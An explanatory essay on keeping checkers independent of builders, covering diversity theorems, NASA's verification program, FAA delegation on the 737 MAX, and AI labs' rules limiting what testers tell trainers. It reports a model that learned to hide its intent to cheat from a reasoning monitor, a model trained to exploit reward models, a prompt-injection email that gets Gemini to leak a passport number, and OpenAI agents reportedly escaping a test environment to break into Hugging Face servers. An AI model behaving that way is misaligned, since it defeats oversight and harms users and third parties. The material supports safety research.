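If the two processes differ, the answer depends on the sign of the covariance. Salako and Strigini use a delivery deadline as an example of a harmful common influence. If the client moves the deadline earlier, both teams have less time and are more likely to get any given case wrong, and if the client moves it later, both improve. The covariance is positive, so separating the teams' deadlines would be better, all else being equal.

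That condition is hard to meet. A manager could avoid the shared deadline by buying one of the two programs ready-made, since its developers worked to a different schedule. But a ready-made program may be better or worse than the one the team would have written, and the theorem does not cover that difference. In an AI company, a release date that puts pressure on both builders and checkers is the same kind of shared influence.

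A negative covariance reverses the advice, because an influence that helps one team whenever it hinders the other is worth keeping. Salako and Strigini suggest letting two teams choose their own algorithms as long as they choose different ones. Suppose one of two algorithms fails on the crosswind case with probability 0.09 and the other with probability 0.01, and nobody knows which is which. If the teams must choose different algorithms, they are not independent, because one team's choice determines the other's. But they fail together with probability 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009, well below the 0.0025 for teams that choose independently.

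If two development methods seem equally good, in the sense that two programs written by the first would fail together as often as two written by the second, then using one method for each program is at least as good as using the same method twice. If a and b are the chances that programs written by the two methods fail on a given input, the chance that both fail is a × b, which is never more than the average of a² and b² because (a − b)² is never negative. Littlewood and Douglas Miller proved this in 1989 for isolated teams, and Salako and Strigini extended it to teams with common influences. A manager who cannot tell which of two languages or testing methods is better therefore has a reason to use both, as Airbus does with languages.

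### The price of isolation

The proof about separate draws assumes that separation leaves each team's own chance of failure unchanged. Boeing argued otherwise. Suppose that in the crosswind example, strict isolation means nobody explains the passage, so each team has to work it out alone and gets the case wrong with a constant probability of 0.07. The teams now fail together with probability 0.07² = 0.0049, compared with 0.0041 when they shared one explanation, because the rise in each team's own chance of failure outweighs the benefit of removing the covariance.

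Isolation is still worthwhile if it raises each team's failure probability from 0.05 to less than the square root of 0.0041, about 0.064. Above that, the teams do better to share an explanation that is misleading half the time.

| Arrangement | Each program fails | Both computers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, a separate explanation for each | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Two teams, one shared explanation | 0.05 | 0.0041 |
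| Two teams, no explanation | 0.07 | 0.0049 |
| One team, one program in both computers | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last row is closest to what Boeing did, and it looks much worse than the others because two copies of a program always fail together. Salako and Strigini object that Boeing's argument presents complete isolation and a single program as the only choices, although a project can also have separate teams that communicate to some degree. On these numbers, two teams that share their explanations are far better than one team.

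A single program could still be more reliable than three written in isolation if communication, and the money saved on the other versions, improved it enough. The 777 has three computers that vote. If three isolated teams each wrote a program that failed with probability 0.07, and the failures were independent, the vote would fail with a probability of about 0.014. To match that, a single program would have to fail a fifth as often as each of theirs. That is a demanding standard, but it assumes independent failures, and the teams would all work from Boeing's specification. If most errors start there, as Rushby holds, the probability of losing the vote would be much higher than 0.014.

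Salako and Strigini found no general rule for whether teams should be allowed to question one another or the project manager, because that depends on whether the benefit of removing specification errors outweighs the harm of spreading assumptions through the answers. Their theorems concern averages over many possible projects with two programs, either of which is enough to keep the system safe. They show which of two policies is better but not by how much, and the failure probabilities in the formulas are usually impossible to estimate for a real project. To judge whether answering the GEC teams' questions helped, Boeing would have needed to know how many errors its answers prevented and how many they introduced into all three programs.

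## NASA's outside verifiers and the 737 MAX's in-house certifiers

Boeing's decision about the 777 concerned the people who write a program, but organizations must also decide where to put the people who check it. NASA pays a separate group in West Virginia to check its most critical software. The FAA must certify an American airliner before an airline can fly it, but it lets manufacturers appoint their own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's appointees did most of this work on the 737 MAX, and two of those airplanes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

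### NASA's program in West Virginia

In 1986, a presidential commission investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and NASA created a safety office, now the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance. In 1988, the National Research Council found that the company that had written the Shuttle's software had also verified and validated it. The council recommended giving independent verification and validation (IV&V) to bodies outside both the Shuttle program and the NASA centers that developed and operated the Shuttle. NASA traces its IV&V program, which dates from 1993, to these two reviews. SpaceNews credits the choice of Fairmont, West Virginia, as the program's site largely to Robert Byrd, a senator from the state who then chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee.

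*NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), an audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, examined the program's spending and how it chose its work. At that time the safety office ran the program, and 224 of its 273 people were contractors. Its fiscal 2014 funding of $39.1 million came from a separate line in NASA's budget that project managers did not control.

Each year NASA's chief engineer asked every NASA location for a list of software under development and picked the projects where failure was most likely and would do the most harm. A board then recommended which of these projects should get funding for verification. The head of the safety office chaired the board, but its members included a representative from each mission directorate, the divisions that run the projects. The divisions whose work might be checked could therefore influence the choice, but they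 did not make the final decision.

For each project chosen, the program wrote a plan explaining to the developers who would check their software and how the checkers would evaluate it and report. Most of the contractors worked in Fairmont, but 22 were based at four NASA centers, which should shorten the delays that Air Force officials had complained about to the Shuttle committee.

Projects also run their own tests, which differ from IV&V in how independent they are. In 2009 NASA identified the software of TDRS-K, a communications satellite, as a candidate for IV&V but had no money for it. The project's managers instead arranged extra checks by people who had not developed the software. The auditors considered those checks technically independent, but not managerially or financially independent, because the project was in charge of them.

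After launch, the software let noise from a gyro, an instrument that senses which way the satellite is pointing, interfere with its operation. The satellite had trouble reaching its proper orbit, and ground controllers had to send up a software change. The IV&V program had listed "achieving orbit" as a high-risk capability and could have examined the gyro's control software, but the auditors did not claim that it would have found the fault. A single case, chosen because something went wrong, is weak evidence of the program's value and cannot show how often a project's own extra checks are good enough. Despite the trouble with this satellite, NASA left the next one in the series, TDRS-L, without IV&V in fiscal 2014, again for lack of money.

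### What the separate budget bought

TDRS-L was one of 17 projects that qualified that year, and the program could fund 13 of them. Four of those 13 depended on an extra $7.8 million from Congress, so checking one project for a year cost a little under $2 million.

In fiscal 2013 NASA's verification program spent $12.3 million of its $37.5 million budget, about 33%, on buildings and administration rather than on checking software. NASA expected that share to reach 42% by 2018, as the total budget fell to $31 million a year.

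The most expensive item was the original building. NASA had paid for it with a grant to West Virginia University's research corporation, which was to own it and cover the upkeep. In 1993 a university official asked Byrd and a West Virginia congressman to help get NASA to pay for the upkeep instead. The auditors could not establish what either man did, but NASA agreed the next month, although it had no legal obligation. It had since spent $82.8 million on the building, which it did not own, including $993,000 for a new roof. In fiscal 2013 NASA paid $3.41 million to operate and maintain the building, which housed about 47 of the program's staff. Renting offices next door for about 144 contractors cost $556,128.

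The auditors estimated that moving out could save up to $9.7 million over four years. At 2014 costs per project, that would pay for IV&V on about one more project each year.

An earlier audit, summarized in SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2003), found that NASA had not ensured that all applicable projects were assessed for IV&V. By 2014 the auditors were satisfied with how NASA identified projects. However, a project that qualified but received no IV&V funding could get a waiver, and the rules did not explicitly require NASA to record why it had accepted the risk. NASA agreed to change this by mid-2015.

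A separate budget protected the checkers from the projects they checked, but not from Congress or NASA's own budget planners, who decided how many projects got checked.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has delegated certification work to qualified people outside the agency for more than 50 years, as U.S. law allows. It used to appoint individual engineers, some of them employees of the manufacturer, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization program, under which it authorizes a company and the company appoints the reviewers. The most detailed account of how this worked on the 737 MAX is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

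Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 delegated reviewers who acted for the FAA. Company managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's experts, which suited the agency because its staff received fewer inquiries. Reviewers could contact the FAA's Boeing office only with technical questions about a documented method of showing that a design met the rules. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

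The FAA's Boeing office had 42 or 45 employees, depending on the source, about 24 of them engineers. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned a panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which found that the office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five airplane programs, some of them new engineers with limited experience. NASA's verification program had about 21 people for each project it checked. The two jobs differ, but not enough for two people to seem sufficient for an airliner program.

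The FAA intended to delegate routine, low-risk items and keep safety-critical or novel ones. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the airplane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The items it first kept and later handed over included safety documents for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight-control function behind both crashes.

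### How MCAS passed review

MCAS was software in the flight control computer that could push the airplane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had a sensor for this on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them, so a single bad sensor could set it off. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the airplane crashed into the Java Sea. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March, it pushed the nose down four times before the airplane crashed.

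People at Boeing had come across parts of the problem years earlier. According to the House committee, Boeing employees worried in June 2013 that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact." They decided to keep calling it MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and a delegated reviewer approved the plan. In September 2020 a Boeing lawyer wrote to the committee that the team had agreed to keep the MCAS name. The committee's staff objected that he had left out the decision to describe it differently to outsiders.

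Early in the program, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he found the condition "catastrophic." Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, according to the committee's report, as quoted in Business Jet Traveler. Several delegated reviewers knew about the test, but none told the FAA, because no rule required them to.

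In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS and gave it more authority to move the tail surface that pitches the nose down. Three FAA offices needed to know:

- The Boeing office had delegated the certification of MCAS. Boeing did not update its certification plans or notify the office, whose staff learned of the redesign after the Lion Air crash.
- The group that set pilot training requirements let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual at about the time of the redesign. It too learned of the change only after the crash.
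- The FAA's test pilots knew, because the redesign affected flight tests in which they took part, but they did not tell the other two.

In June 2016 a Boeing test pilot had trouble keeping the airplane in trim because MCAS kept activating, and a delegated reviewer asked whether pilots could counteract it. Boeing determined that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Another reviewer asked how MCAS would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, which later triggered it in both crashes. His colleagues largely dismissed the question, and neither concern reached the FAA.

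Boeing's answer on repeated activation addressed verification but not validation. MCAS passes verification if no requirement rules out repeated activation. Validation would have required Boeing to consider what a crew could manage if the nose kept dropping.

The Transportation Department's inspector general described the same gap in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021). Although the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that FAA guidance did not adequately address new technology in an existing model. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airplane the FAA had first certified in 1967, so the review focused on what had changed.

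### Pressure on the reviewers and on the FAA

In November 2016, at the height of MAX certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated reviewers about undue pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39% reported pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's staff described the 39% in one place as having experienced undue pressure and in another as having perceived potential pressure, which is a weaker finding. Michael Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, former leaders of the MAX program, told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

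The FAA already had reason to worry because in December 2015 it had settled 13 enforcement cases with Boeing, covering several airplane programs. The settlement barred the two most senior people in Boeing's delegated unit from advocating for the company.

Between October 2019 and February 2020, the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff at the agency's request. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents believed that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions, and 54% thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to arriving at "a knife fight with Nerf weapons." Only 25% of the 7,147 staff responded, all after the two crashes, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Across the safety organization, 69%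 of respondents were comfortable reporting safety concerns.

An earlier dispute, over the Boeing 787, suggests that the pressure could affect decisions. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the 787's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. FAA managers did not back the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which approved the batteries without an enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s produced fire or smoke, and the FAA grounded every 787. According to Collins, the FAA then required the kind of container its engineer had recommended.

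### The case for delegation

Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate because, as the House committee's staff acknowledged, regulators have limited staff and manufacturers' engineers know the product better. Mike Sinnett, Boeing's chief engineer for the 787, put that airplane's certification at 200,000 hours. At 1,800 hours a year per person, that would occupy all 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office for more than four years, with no time for Boeing's other airplanes.

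The MAX also offers some support for the second reason. Boeing's own reviewers noticed that MCAS activated repeatedly and asked about false sensor readings. An outside engineer with a few weeks to read the documents might never have thought to raise these issues.

The FAA also pointed to the safety record of U.S. airlines, which had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 on roughly 10.5 million or more flights a year. After the House report appeared, the agency called its certification processes "well-established," said they had consistently produced safe designs, and promised to learn from the crashes, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The airlines' record is good, but it does not settle the argument about the 2005 program, because many of the airliners flying in those years were older designs that the FAA had certified under the previous system.

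Three unions representing FAA staff had disputed the logic in February 2017, a month before the MAX was certified. They objected to an FAA plan that, by their account, would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60% and rely more on later audits, which they warned were unlikely to find an unsafe feature. They argued that it contradicted "human nature" to assume that a company with a large financial stake would always judge its own compliance correctly. A 2015 inspector general's audit had already found that the FAA's oversight of delegated companies often turned up minor matters such as paperwork errors.

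### Which kind of independence failed

IEEE's three grades of independence can be applied to both NASA's outside verifiers and the 737 MAX's in-house certifiers. The FAA's Boeing office needs its own row in the table because it was supposed to check the in-house certifiers.

| Checker | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's IV&V program (2014) | Rigorous: its own analysts, tools and plans | Rigorous: answers to the safety office, although project divisions help choose what it checks | Rigorous: its own budget, which NASA and Congress can cut |
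| Boeing's delegated reviewers | Conditional: able to judge the design, but steeped in the company's assumptions | Minimal: Boeing appointed and supervised them and limited their contact with the FAA | Minimal: Boeing paid them |
| The FAA's Boeing office | Conditional: its own engineers, but too few, and dependent on what Boeing told them | Rigorous on paper, weaker when senior managers sided with Boeing | Rigorous: public money |

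Managerial independence failed most clearly. Boeing's reviewers had doubts about MCAS, but their colleagues explained the doubts away and no one pursued them further. One reviewer who was required to report such doubts directly to the FAA could have changed that without any new technical insight.

Technical and financial independence were also compromised. Boeing's engineers and reviewers shared assumptions about how quickly pilots react, and kept them after the simulator test gave reason for doubt. The effect of financial dependence is harder to isolate. Because Boeing both paid and managed the reviewers, nobody can tell from the survey whether those who feared consequences were worried about their salaries or their supervisors. The House committee also studied an airplane that had crashed twice, and reviewers under the same arrangement may have stopped other faults that never became public.

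### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law in December 2020. Most of its delegation provisions cover who manages the reviewers and whom they can talk to.

Companies still select their reviewers, but the FAA must approve anyone selected on or after January 1, 2022, according to the provision's text on GovInfo. The FAA must also continuously try to eliminate or minimize companies' interference with reviewers' duties. According to a Congressional Research Service summary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the law made such interference illegal, including undue pressure and assigning reviewers work unrelated to certification. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* lists civil penalties for supervisors who break this rule. It also lists new FAA safety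 advisors who communicate with reviewers throughout certification, which addresses the barrier between Boeing's reviewers and the agency.

Congress also removed its 2018 instruction that the FAA "delegate fully" to an authorized company the functions in the company's procedures manual, according to the notes to the U.S. Code on CustomsMobile. Other provisions required manufacturers to adopt formal safety management systems, ordered an independent review of Boeing's delegated unit, and created teams of experts from the FAA and other agencies to help review novel designs.

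These measures strengthen managerial independence and give the FAA more technical help. The manufacturer still pays the reviewers, so their financial independence remains minimal. The law relies on penalties and contact with the FAA to offset this.

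## Rules that limit what AI testers tell model trainers

Some AI developers deliberately limit what the people who test a model can tell the people who train it. These rules keep trainers from fitting the model to its test. The isolation rules at UCLA, where a coordinating team controlled every message, instead kept two programming teams from making the same mistake. The AI rules also restrict a different channel from the one involved in the 737 MAX, where reviewers inside Boeing had doubts about MCAS that never reached the regulator.

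### What happens when trainers see the questions

Suppose a red team writes 1,000 harmful requests, chosen to represent the far larger number that users could send, and the model answers 100 of them. The red team can fairly estimate that the model answers about 10% of such requests. If the red team then gives the 100 failures to the model trainers, they can add each one to the training examples, paired with a refusal. The next version refuses all 1,000 requests.

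On requests that nobody has tested, the failure rate may have fallen only from 10% to 9%, because the model has learned those 100 requests and little else. This is called overfitting. A score of zero no longer shows whether the model refuses harmful requests in general or only these particular ones. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in the Google DeepMind post *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student who glimpses the exam questions beforehand and then gets full marks.

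The red team could instead keep its test held out, meaning that the trainers are not allowed to see its content, and report only that the model is weak on requests disguised as fiction. The trainers would then have to write their own examples of such requests. If the training worked, the model would do better on the red team's fictional requests without having seen them, and the score would still measure the same thing as before.

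Trainers can learn something about a test from its scores alone if they can request them often enough. Suppose they have 20 versions of a model, each with a true rate of answering 10% of harmful requests, and they test all 20 on the same 1,000 requests. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will typically score about 8.2%. The trainers would choose that version and report an improvement that does not exist, even though none of them has read the questions.

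### Google DeepMind's held-out tests

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, describes such a rule in its model cards, the short public documents that explain how a developer built and tested a model. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025), evaluators outside the model development team ran "assurance evaluations" to guide release decisions. The model team received high-level findings but not the prompt sets, which were withheld "to prevent overfitting" and to keep the results useful for those decisions. The Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed the results and decided whether to release the model.

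The restriction applied to the people training the model. For the Gemini 2.5 models, Google DeepMind also gave the findings to the deployment teams, who used them in adding protections such as safety filters. If safeguard developers had received the evaluation prompts, they could have overfitted a filter to them, just as trainers can overfit a model.

Three months later, the list of evaluations in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) no longer includes assurance evaluations, and the card mentions neither the council nor held-out prompts. The outside role now belongs to red teaming, which "specialist teams who sit outside of the model development team" carry out. Google DeepMind kept this wording in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, and its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) places these teams in Google's Trust & Safety organization. Its *Gemini 3.8 Flash*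 (2026), published in September, keeps the limit on feedback: "High-level findings are fed back to the model team."

| Model card | Who tests | What the model team receives | Prompts held out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Evaluators outside the model team | High-level findings | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Specialist red teams outside the model team | High-level findings | Not stated |
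| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | The same, in Trust & Safety | High-level findings | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Specialist red teams outside the model team | High-level findings | Not stated |

Google DeepMind still says that it uses separate testers and limits their feedback to model trainers, but it is unclear whether it still holds out the test prompts. It may only have shortened its description. A sentence about child safety thresholds that appeared under assurance evaluations in 2025 appears almost unchanged under red teaming in 2026, which suggests that some of the same work continues under another name. Google's guidance for developers, still online in April 2026, also describes assurance evaluations by a group outside the model team, with "only high-level insights" going back into training. But it calls the datasets "strictly managed," which is a weaker commitment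 than holding them out.

The missing words matter because limiting feedback protects a test only if trainers have no other way to read the questions. They matter less where people invent new attacks for each model, since the old questions then help a trainer little. But Google DeepMind also compares each model's safety results with an earlier model's. That comparison is easiest to make fairly when the questions stay the same, and trainers could overfit to those questions.

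### A test neither side can read

Outside evaluators have a similar problem. If they send their questions to a company's servers, the company could read them. If the company instead gives them the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it risks its intellectual property. Google had relied on contracts and on "zero-logging" arrangements, under which it keeps no record of the questions.

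In August 2026, Isaac and colleagues announced a pilot that replaces some of this trust with cryptography. The evaluator's questions and a Gemini Flash Lite model go into a sealed computing environment, where cryptographic checks let the evaluator verify that Google cannot read the questions and let Google verify that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. The partners are the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons.

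The pilot covers only outside evaluations of one small model, so it does not show what trainers can see of Google's internal tests. The sealed environment also runs on Google's own cloud service. Still, if the technology works as described, employees could not break the rule out of curiosity and would find it much harder to break through carelessness.

### Keeping a model's reasoning from its graders

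Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safeguard developers can run a monitor that checks it for signs of cheating or deception. The monitor is useful only while the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and training can stop this from being true, just as it can make a test unreliable.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose the grader reads the model's reasoning and takes off points whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can raise its score by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. The grader rewards both equally if it has no other way to detect cheating.

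Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalized it when a monitor found the intention to cheat in its reasoning (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but still cheated often, and the monitor then missed most of the cheating.

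In September 2026, OpenAI said that it hides a model's written reasoning from the automated graders during reinforcement learning, which in effect reserves the reasoning for the monitor. The drawback is that trainers who see a model plan to cheat cannot simply penalize the plan. They have to fix the task so that cheating no longer earns points.

Such a barrier depends on software, so an ordinary programming error can breach it. In April 2026, when Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, it disclosed that a technical error had let the code that assigns rewards see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This was a common-cause failure, because one mistake weakened the case for trusting the written reasoning of three models.

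The 8% figure does not measure how much harm the error did. A model can carry a habit learned on one kind of task to others, so the effect could be wider than the share of episodes suggests. It could also be negligible if the reward code did not use the information it received. Anthropic could state a share only because it was able to identify the affected episodes afterward.

### Auditors who did not know what to look for

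Trainers can also withhold information from testers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, Marks and colleagues had one team train a model with a hidden objective and asked four other teams to find out what was wrong with it, without telling them the objective or how the trainers had instilled it.

The objective concerned reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. The trainers first taught the model about supposed errors in these systems, for example that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited errors it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had acquired a general aim of pleasing the reward models, regardless of what the user wanted.

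Three of the four teams discovered the objective, and all three could examine the model's weights and training data. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would. The successful teams' techniques included searches of the training data, attacks meant to make the model reveal the objective, and sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

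Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effects of skill and luck. The trainers had also planted documents about reward models in the data, and an objective that arose by accident might leave no such evidence there. But the result fits IEEE's idea of technical independence, since the auditors had the developers' materials without their explanation of them.

That combination is hard to achieve with a sealed test like Google's, where the evaluator never sees the weights. This kind of test suits evaluators who already know which questions to ask and need a score they can trust. Evaluators looking for unknown flaws need more access, which also exposes them more to the developers' way of thinking. They can limit this exposure with information walls among their own staff, as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, does in its work inside AI companies.

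### Red teams that know too much

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, found the same tension in interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. The interviewees included staff of technology companies, outside contractors, university researchers and people on government projects. One university researcher said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same path, "getting into their defense trap and being less creative."

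In terms of the difficulty function, this kind of knowledge raises the covariance between the builder's mistakes and the checker's. The red team becomes better at finding faults in the places the developers thought about, where they have probably already fixed the most. This effect could be larger or smaller than any benefit the red team gets from knowing the system. The researcher's remark is an opinion, and Ren and colleagues did not measure how many faults either kind of red team found.

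Another participant, an outside expert, said a manager told the red teamers to use their imagination and leave out attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed those. If the manager was wrong about any of these attacks, neither group would check it. Avizienis would have called this a fault leak, since an assumption about the developers' work had passed to the people supposed to test that work.

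Some organizations hardly separated testers from developers. One participant said that in a working day he gathered information on new threats, attacked the system, wrote up the results and suggested improvements to the departments responsible. Another's team simulated attacks on an app and then worked out how to fix the problems they found. People who have to fix the faults they find may be less eager to look for them, but they will understand what they are fixing.

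Two participants worked from lists of banned words. The outside expert received between four and five thousand terms, compiled by government agencies and internet monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat any of them. The other, at a social media company, said his team discussed only the keywords assigned to them. Such a list is a worse test than one that trainers have merely seen, because a developer who had it could block exactly those terms and pass without making the system safer.

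### Red teams that arrive too late

Participants in the same interviews also described problems with keeping red teams at a distance. Eleven said that red teaming began after the software had been built, and four described testing just before public release. A serious finding that late can mean expensive redesign and a missed deadline. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

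A second contractor's team tested weather prediction software. The team found a way into the system and paused the sensors connected to the AI, and the defenders could not fix the weakness. According to the contractor, the leadership was at first amused by the false disaster reports the team had generated and considered using them for publicity. Later it ordered the team to stop the attacks.

Ren and colleagues conclude that organizations should involve red teams throughout development, when changes are still easy to make. That would address the timing but would not by itself have helped the contractors, because the people who told them to stop could have done so at any stage. The contractors lacked the managerial independence that IEEE describes, and a reporting line outside the project would have addressed that more directly.

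The interviews are better evidence that these things happen than of how often they happen. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and referrals. The participants averaged 26 years old, and more than half had less than a year of red teaming experience. None described a large developer with a long-established safety organization, and testing practices in China may differ from those at American companies.

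### What trainers lose

A rule that limits feedback also limits what trainers can learn. If the red team finds that the chatbot explains how to make a poisonous gas when asked in Icelandic, the team can report a weakness in languages with few training examples, and that summary is enough for the trainers to add examples in several such languages. But if a failure depends on an odd combination of phrasing and context, the trainers may be unable to reproduce it from a summary, and the model keeps failing.

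Google DeepMind's security work on Gemini 2.5 illustrates what trainers can gain from attacks. In one scenario, an attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions, designed to make the model send the user's passport number to the attacker when the user asks for a summary. The testers used three automated methods to search for instructions that worked, then tried the best ones on 500 invented conversations not used in the search.

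| Search method | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model rewrites the instructions, guided by the target's probability of obeying | 68.0% | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| Random text added to the instructions, kept if it helps | 67.2% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| A search through creative scenarios such as role-play, using only the target's replies | 98.4% | 53.6% | 30.8% |

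The percentages are the share of conversations in which the attack got the passport number. Google DeepMind attributes the improvement in Gemini 2.5 to training on similar attacks. Other differences between the models may have contributed, and two of the three methods still succeeded more than 60% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, a drop from 67.2% to 4.2% is a large gain to give up to keep the test separate from training.

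Developers can limit what testers tell trainers and still use test failures to correct a model if they keep two sets of tests. Google's guidance to developers describes this division. The model team runs development evaluations throughout training and uses the failures it finds to correct the model, while a group outside that team keeps the assurance evaluations to itself until a milestone. The trainers miss only the details of the second set. Red teams could also give trainers their old questions after writing new ones, so that trainers could eventually learn from every failure.

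Both arrangements cost money because someone has to write and renew a second set of questions, which must differ from the first in more than wording. If the outside group uses the same list of topics as the trainers, or the same model to generate its questions, both sets can miss the same problems. A model can then pass a test its trainers have never seen and still have those problems.

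## OpenAI: safety teams formed, merged and reassigned

A company can keep its model trainers from seeing a test and still have one manager in charge of both the trainers and the testers. OpenAI's safety staff have changed teams and managers several times since 2023. Since July 2026 they have reported to an executive who also oversees research.

### Who has owned safety work

In July 2023 OpenAI formed Superalignment, a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company gave it four years, according to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, and promised it about a fifth of its computing power. Three months later OpenAI set up Preparedness. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), at the end of that year Preparedness tested the newest models for catastrophic risks,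 Superalignment focused on future superintelligent ones, and a third team, Safety Systems, dealt with products already on sale.

| Team | Existed | Task | Led by | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Controlling AI far more capable than people | Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Jan Leike | OpenAI dissolved it after both leaders resigned |
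| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AI that matches people at most work | Miles Brundage | OpenAI moved its staff to other teams when Brundage left |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | Josh Achiam | OpenAI reassigned its six or seven staff |
| Preparedness | From October 2023 | Testing for catastrophic risks | Dylan Scandinaro, from February 2026 | Disputed |
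| Safety Systems | Still exists | Safety of existing products | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke, then Saachi Jain | Placed under the head of research and safety in July 2026 |

When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to "shiny products." The promised fifth of computing power was the closest any of these teams came to having its own budget, but OpenAI still controlled the computers, so Superalignment never had financial independence in IEEE's sense. Brundage gave a different reason for leaving, writing in October 2024 that it is hard to be impartial about an organization while working there.

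According to AI CERTs' *OpenAI Shake-Up Tests Future Of AI Safety Teams* (2026), OpenAI described Mission Alignment as a support function and said the team's staff would continue similar work elsewhere in the company. The team had never tested models, so its closure is weaker evidence of how OpenAI checks its models than the other changes are.

The July 2026 reorganization affected the people who test models. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a Wired report, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems for two years, was leaving, and Jain replaced him as interim head, reporting to Glaese. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research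 as head of safety exits* (2026) counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead.

OpenAI's safety teams, unlike the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center, now have a manager who is also responsible for some of the research they check. If a test might delay a research project, she has to weigh her safety duties against her research duties.

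### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026): "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

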